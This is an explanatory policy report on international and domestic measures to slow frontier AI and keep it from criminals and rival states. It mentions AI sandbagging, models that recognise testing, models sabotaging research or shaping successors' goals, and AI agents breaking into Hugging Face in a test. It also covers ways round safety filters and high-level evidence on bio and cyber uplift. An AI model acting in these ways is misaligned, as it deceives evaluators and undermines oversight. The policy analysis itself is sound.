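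The 25% rule has a different problem, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. A regulator who knows less than the company would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. The project would therefore make the company publish the code and results. If a company used this compute to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The project suggests starting at about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

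Compute shares are also easy to reverse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could move its chips back to research and make a sudden jump in capabilities. Researchers call this unused potential an *overhang*. In a race between two states, each would have to worry that the other was about to switch its chips back.

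### Which models may help to build the next

A government could also restrict the AI systems that do the research instead of restricting compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this delay among Amodei's principles for legislation as a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

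Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months. Under a 90-day wait, each new model could begin to help with research just as the next one was ready. Under the nine-month rule, researchers would always be working with a model three generations behind the latest. Neither rule would slow research much if new models were hardly better at it than old ones, but the nine-month rule would take away most of the benefit if each model were far better than the last. The AI Futures Project thinks the rule could appeal to people who doubt that AI will ever dramatically accelerate research, because they would expect it to have little effect.

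An age limit also becomes stricter as progress accelerates, so the parties would not have to revise it to keep up, as they would a FLOP threshold. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, a nine-month-old model is as far behind the frontier as an 18-month-old one used to be.

The project sees two further advantages. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give outsiders time to find problems. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

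Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice, but some cases are difficult. A company has to run its newest model to test it, and may also want to use it for safety research or to monitor other systems. Allowing any of these uses would give the company a chance to describe ordinary research as one of them. Auditors would also have to stop researchers from asking the public version of the new model their questions.

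Under an agreement between states, inspectors would need proof of which model was running. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, says technical tools might provide such proof, for example by showing that the model a company uses for internal research is one that has passed certain tests. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot records network traffic and repeats some of the computation to see whether the results match. That could show which model produced an answer, but not whether a researcher used the answer to design a better model.

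The AI Futures Project modelled the effects of the compute shares and the nine-month rule. For the shares, it assumed that the minimums take effect when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. The company then uses 5% of its compute to improve capabilities, and its published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. For its baseline, the project used two of its forecasters' median assumptions about how quickly AI would otherwise progress.

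In these projections, the nine-month age limit allows faster progress than the compute shares while AI is less capable, and slower progress once it is more capable. The compute shares add most of their extra time early on. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI systems can help with safety research, so the age limit suits it better. But this result depends on new models being much more useful to researchers than old ones. If DeepMind's steady trend continued everywhere, an age limit would slow the race very little, while a large cut in research compute would still have some effect.

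### Research topics and researchers

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further and bans some research altogether, because better algorithms and data would otherwise undo its limits on compute. It divides "restricted research" into a controlled category, which inspectors would monitor, and a banned category. Inspectors would also get to know people who work in neighbouring fields.

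Few people do frontier AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments could interview the most important researchers and offer asylum and money to those who report violations.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such a ban, many of them with precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, although none has done so. A US programme for reporting financial fraud gives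 whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A ban might work mainly by discouraging people from doing the research. Scher guesses that it would reduce total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative. If the reduction applied evenly to the companies' 5,000 technical staff, the effort of 50 to 500 people would remain. That could still be a serious programme if a government had recruited the most capable staff. Criminal penalties do little to deter researchers whose own government has ordered the work.

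Such a programme could begin with very little hardware. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing these larger tests.

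Scher describes one way to take advantage of this. Suppose a hidden laboratory uses a few secret chips to discover a more efficient training method. To benefit from it, the laboratory wants to train a large model, but the parties already monitor the largest data centres. Inspectors there review the code for each large training run, probably with automated tools that keep most of it confidential, and look for methods that nobody had used before the ban. They might never find the laboratory, but they could stop it from using its discovery at scale. This approach fails if the laboratory also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

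Automation makes that problem worse. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who may talk, travel or change their minds. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it needs only chips and a capable model. Governments may then find it easier to justify intrusive monitoring, since watching an AI system raises fewer legal objections than watching a scientist. But a project can copy an AI system any number of times, and small models can run on ordinary computers. A research ban would therefore be easier to verify if states agreed to it before AI could replace the experts.

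The parties would also have to define the banned topics. Scher leaves the definition open, although many of his mechanisms depend on it. Inspectors could enforce a ban on all new training partly by checking whether chips are training or running models, but most realistic definitions would require them to understand an experiment's purpose. Scher also warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

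### Ceilings on measured capability

An agreement could also put a ceiling on how capable AI becomes, rather than restricting the compute, models and researchers that go into AI research. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grew and as people became more capable.

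Such a rule needs a measurement. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Suppose it reads a four-token passage and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this root, so the model has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or *loss*. With natural logarithms, the two models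 have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. These differences look small, but progress has become much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years. At the new rate, it would take less than five months.

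Under Pachocki's proposal, companies might agree not to train a model below, for instance, 0.70 until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such a limit has an advantage over a cap on FLOP because better methods for the initial training, or *pretraining*, let a developer reach the same perplexity with less compute but don't allow the developer to go below the limit.

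Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems or write code, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to manipulate, and expects a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

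OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so companies might replace one kind of risky progress with another.

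Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe how a developer could manipulate perplexity scores by building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite, so the model would look useless by this measure. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a developer could choose a less obvious one, such as changing how the model divides text into tokens or training it to predict something other than the next token. Auditors would need to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal hidden abilities.

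Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances made after pretraining, and he suggested combining it with other measurements. He also said that comparing companies is difficult. OpenAI calculated its figures on text from its own codebase, which competitors can't use, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts. Pachocki didn't say who would judge compliance.

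Despite their criticisms, Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as long as a reasonable third party enforces it. They accept that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better systems under the limit. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them until the limit ends. But they argue that even a temporary delay gives people more time, and that companies could later limit reinforcement learning and research into new pretraining methods. Their case depends on companies adding those limits. A ceiling on pretraining alone seems a weak way to slow a race, because reinforcement learning gives competitors an obvious way to continue.

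Parties could instead measure the finished model with a broad index like the one METR used at Anthropic. This would count the gains from reinforcement learning, but a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and checking the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Scher is more doubtful because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

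Even honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Rival governments would have more reason to contest such a judgement.

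### From company rules to an international agreement

Only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote its restrictions as a treaty. The AI Futures Project designed its rules for the US government to impose on American companies, and Amodei's waiting period is part of a plan for legislation. OpenAI's proposal relies on companies committing to shared limits.

A country can start slowing its research before a rival agrees to do the same, but it can't keep this up for long. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months in raw capability. It estimates that China would take longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped, about a year, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. An international agreement could extend the slowdown to years or even decades. But if the agreement then collapsed, both sides might have large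 stocks of chips that they could suddenly use for research. *AI 2040*, the project's earlier scenario for an international agreement, therefore includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

The project would keep broadly similar rules in an international version, but strengthen the checks. The United States and China would have to agree on auditors and might demand more access to each other's companies. They would also need safeguards against a government tampering with the hardware in its own data centres or hiding some of its chips. The project recommends developing devices that monitor the connections between chips, and modified machines that can run models but not train them. Without this preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to prove that it had stopped.

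It would also extend the duty to publish from safety research to all AI research. Inspectors could then compare a company's work with what it had published, and competitors would gain little from keeping a discovery secret. If the American government did this alone, it would give American methods away, but under an agreement it would receive China's in return.

For now, IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants American companies and the government's AI testing centre to build a data centre where outsiders can check everything the chips do.

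## What must be regulated to keep AI from terrorists and criminals?

Limits on training and research delay better models, but they leave every existing model in use. A terrorist or criminal group can use a frontier model that somebody else has trained instead of training its own, and running a copy takes very little hardware.

Take Qwen3-235B, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. The model has 235 billion parameters, the numbers in its weights, but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so a long job of 100 million tokens needs about

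2 × 22 billion × 100 million = 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That is about a millionth of the training compute. Four H100s have enough memory to hold the model if each parameter takes one byte, and at a tenth of their peak speed they would finish the job in about three hours. Training the model on the same four chips would take about 95 years, even at 40% of peak speed. Adapting a finished model also takes little compute. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of new text would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

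The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, four times what this example requires. Many users need even less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching the performance of frontier models within a year.

A cap on training helps with future models, since nobody can steal or publish a model that doesn't exist, but it would have to be low. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Grok 4 about 86 times as much, although the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped Grok 4 but allowed an open-weight model that is about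 as capable.

### How much models help an attacker

The best evidence on biology comes from two experiments with very different results. One, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

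So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

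In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on biology work done at a computer, such as solving virology problems and designing experiments. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using models and using only the internet, and 47 with scientific training did one or the other. They had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many tests, the models did better alone than when novices used them.

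The results are compatible if laboratory skill is harder to get from a chatbot than knowledge is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, draws this distinction and adds that specialists in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. But it reports work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, so the gap between knowledge and laboratory skill may be narrowing.

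Both experiments tested novices with models that are now more than a year old. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality is probably a more realistic threat, and the public evidence on such people comes mainly from the AI companies. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial from early 2026 in which participants wrote a virology protocol. Those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6. In another trial, participants planned a biological catastrophe, and no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model.

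Anthropic has since become more worried. In June, it judged that without safeguards, its next model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

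A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, so a model can do much more of the work. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed in public code but not yet in users' browsers. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

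Such results measure what a model can do, not how much damage criminals do with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in simulated company networks, which AISI cautions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* have no active defenders. An attack on one of these networks involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, as in the calculation above. At advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro does not get as far.

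The evidence is therefore stronger for cyber misuse, where a capable model is nearly all an attacker needs. In biology an attacker still needs materials and practical skill, so governments can regulate something other than AI. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA worldwide. In both fields, an agreement about AI would have to control who can use capable models. A group can get access to one through a company that hosts it, by stealing the weights, or by downloading weights a developer has published.

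### Customer checks and refusals

A company that hosts a model keeps control over who uses it and for what. Emery‑Xu and colleagues see a case for hosting advanced AI in this way instead of giving users the models themselves, provided that governments set up the rules before the technology spreads.

A treaty could require each party to make anyone who hosts a model above an agreed level of capability do three things: block requests for help with specified kinds of attack, check the identity and purpose of customers who want sensitive functions, and keep records to spot misuse spread over many conversations. Companies already do versions of all three. Anthropic sells the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it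 directly. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of the earlier Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and that the company passed a broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

Customer checks matter because it is often unclear from a request what it is for. A security team and a criminal may both ask a model to show that a flaw is exploitable. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated harmful purpose. A model also can't check a customer's credentials by itself, so the company providing it has to check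 them before granting access. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another of the company's recent models.

Refusals have been easy to get around. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. The models were from 2025, and filters have improved since. As of September, Anthropic had found no bypass it rated as critical in Fable 5.1's filters. But tighter filters also turn away more legitimate users. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1 will block some harmless work, which matters to the biologists and security staff who would use it for defence.

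These duties are fairly easy to inspect. Monitors from another country could send a company test requests, as CAISI does, or try to open accounts under false names. They could do this without seeing the weights, but they would need an agreed set of tests that the parties keep secret from the companies.

A criminal refused by one company can try another, so the duties would have to cover every company that hosts a model of similar ability, including cloud companies that host other developers' open-weight models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. If a treaty let each country choose how strict to be, attackers would use the least strict service.

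### Security levels for model weights

Someone who steals the weights can avoid all of these checks by running the model without the company's filters and records. A treaty could require developers to protect weights to a minimum standard, and could raise that standard as models become more dangerous.

Most discussion of such standards uses a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

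| Level | Attackers that a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the weights are a top priority |

SL3 looks like the natural minimum for keeping weights from criminals and terrorists. The two higher levels concern theft by states, which matters here mainly because a state could pass on or lose what it stole. SL3 may also become harder to reach. Nevo, the lead researcher behind the scale, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A developer that could stop a crime syndicate in 2024 might need better defences to stop the same syndicate now.

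Developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, so a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate. Companies have some reason to withhold this, since a precise account of their weaknesses would help thieves. But a government can't currently tell from public information whether a rival's companies would meet SL3, so a treaty would need inspectors who report a pass or a fail without publishing the details.

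The top level is still years away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls meant to protect against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version covers buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to plan. IFP wants American defence and intelligence agencies to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that no accepted official standard exists yet.

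Weights are a definite thing to protect, because a developer can list every copy and restrict access to the computers that hold them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research ideas are harder to protect, because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a short conversation. But those ideas are of little use to a group that wants to use a model unless it has a large computing cluster. A rule about weights is therefore much better suited to misuse than to a race between states.

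### Conditions on publishing weights

A criminal has no reason to steal a model if one almost as good is free to download. In 2026, open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap vary by test.

AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others requiring an expert with ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it was almost seven months behind. Open models had been catching up, since AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. CAISI also puts GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber capability, and about six months behind overall.

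Epoch AI estimated that open models were an average of four months behind the leading models overall in the first part of 2026, up from its estimate of three months the previous October. It put the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to public tests, in which case the smaller estimates understate the gap.

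AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. That time may be more valuable than before, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match those jumps on the same schedule.

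A treaty could try to lengthen the gap by making developers test a model before publishing its weights, forbidding publication above a certain level of capability, or imposing a delay while defenders prepare. Testers would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to prompts and says the model is at least as easy to misuse as the results show, because people who host it themselves can switch off its refusals. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its work with recent open models.

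Developers could instead build models that lack dangerous knowledge. The Singapore Consensus lists two research priorities for doing this. One is shared filters that keep material about weapons out of training data, and the other is ways to remove knowledge from a finished model so that nobody can easily train it back in. A treaty could require either one before a model is published. Both are still research goals, and they suit biology better than cybersecurity, where the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

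Under such rules, many people would lose some of the benefits of open models, which AISI lists at length even though it worries about open weights. A hospital or a government can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study its internal workings, and some of AISI's safety research depends on that. Open models also limit the power of the companies that host closed ones. For example, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has tried to stop rivals from using Fable 5 for research that might help them train frontier models. Nobody can impose that restriction on users of a downloaded model.

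Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue could be right about defenders like Hugging Face, whose expert staff can put a new model to work within hours, and Papadatos could be right about most hospitals and small firms, which lack such staff.

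The argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models is that publication can't be undone. A company that finds its hosted model is more dangerous than it thought can add a filter the same day, but it can't add one to copies of public weights that are already on private computers no one monitors. This argument is weak for a model that adds little to what is already available, and much stronger for one that would give a small group an ability defenders can't yet counter. A treaty could therefore leave most open models alone and restrict only those above a threshold, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure it.

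### One publisher that ignores the rules

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries agree not to publish models above some level of cyber capability, and one company elsewhere publishes such a model anyway. Within hours, people in every country have copies. Filters and customer checks on models of equal or lower ability lose most of their value against a determined attacker, who will use the published model instead. The rules still limit misuse of more capable models. If the company keeps publishing new models six months behind the frontier, the treaty delays attackers' access to each new level of capability by about six months.

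Governments could respond by making websites remove the model and forbidding cloud companies to host it. That would discourage casual misuse, but it would not stop a group with a few chips of its own. Companies that had obeyed the treaty would lose customers to the free model and have good reason to ask their governments to lift the restrictions.

The strongest open-weight models on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026 came from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, so an agreement between the United States and China could for now cover most publishers of such models. However, the United States has barely begun to regulate their publication at home. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers certain closed frontier models but has so far left out open ones.

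More companies will be able to train a dangerous model as training gets cheaper and as they learn from the leaders' models, including through distillation. A treaty on model weights therefore needs other measures alongside it. Some, such as screening DNA orders and delivering software fixes to users faster, would help no matter who publishes the model. Others would limit how many companies can train a dangerous model. Companies in countries that never joined the agreement would be the hardest to limit.

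## What keeps advanced AI from states outside the agreement?

A state outside the agreement can do much more than a criminal group, such as pay for large training runs, order its intelligence agencies to steal model weights and build up its own chip industry. But a frontier AI programme needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments that want to limit proliferation have therefore focused on chips and the machines that make them. The United States has restricted sales of both to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best evidence so far of how such a rule works against a determined state that has not agreed to it.

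### From lithography machine to server

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and pay factories called *foundries* to make them. A foundry spends months building up each silicon wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines that print circuits with light. TSMC is the dominant foundry, and its main rivals are Samsung and Intel. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and small groups of American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment.

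A finished processor needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. Without this memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. In *advanced packaging*, a manufacturer joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, so that data travels only millimetres. TSMC does most of this work too.

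Firms such as Foxconn, Dell and Super Micro then build the packaged chips into servers, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before they reach a data centre. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each of these sales creates an opportunity for smuggling.

The early steps in the AI supply chain are even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear technology. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers.

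### Controls on machines and controls on chips

A ban on selling chips to states outside the agreement works quickly. A developer that had planned to install 100,000 new chips next spring has to find them elsewhere or do without. A ban on selling chipmaking machines has little effect at first, because factories go on using the equipment they already have. It matters some years later, when those states would otherwise have opened new factories.

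A ban on chipmaking machines also stays effective longer than a ban on chips. A chip ban stops working once the target country can make good chips itself, but to escape a machine ban, the country has to reproduce some of the most complicated equipment ever built. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Chinese foundries have instead used older machines to print fine patterns in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

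Chipmaking machines are also much easier to police than chips. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus. ASML sells a few dozen a year, and its own engineers install and maintain them. Nvidia's chips number in the millions, and a server holding eight of them fits on a pallet. Spare parts and older machines are harder to track than EUV machines, but they go to a fairly small number of factories.

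Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines depend on each other. If a country can't buy foreign chips but can buy the machines, its own chipmakers gain a protected market and the equipment to supply it. If it can buy chips but not the machines, it can still build a frontier model, though it remains dependent on foreign suppliers.

### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

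The first American export rules for AI chips, issued in October 2022, covered the most powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market, and a year later the US government tightened the limits to cover those too. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and in December it began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term expansion of the controls that has proceeded "in fits and starts".

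Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

Chinese chipmakers have not filled the gap. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, makes slower chips than Nvidia and fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply chip speed by volume and calculate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

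Satellite images support this. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI. Yet they estimate that it has only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the main constraint.

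Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects American compute as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. Under the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the second, it cracks down on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200s.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
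|---|---|---|---|
| Allow controlled access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strictly | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2030, strict enforcement of chip controls makes a large difference if Chinese chipmaking is still weak (17 times instead of 5) but a much smaller one if it is strong (5 times instead of 3). Chip controls therefore keep most of their value only while the controls on chipmaking machines remain effective.

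The value of a temporary lead depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect AI systems could soon build their successors without human help, and that whoever gets there first may gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and others regard self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. They say tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner. If the first group is right about the timing, a chip ban that works for three years may be enough. If progress is gradual, the controls on machines matter more, and so does the effect of denial on China's willingness to sign any agreement.

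### Smuggling

By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner compares that with the number of chips in one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. If the smuggled chips were all H100s and one developer had them, it could do four training runs of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each taking 100 days.

The estimate is uncertain because it has to include smuggling that nobody has detected. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers then have to guess what share of all smuggling those schemes represent, and Feldgoise points out that the estimate changes greatly depending on whether 50% or 90% remains hidden.

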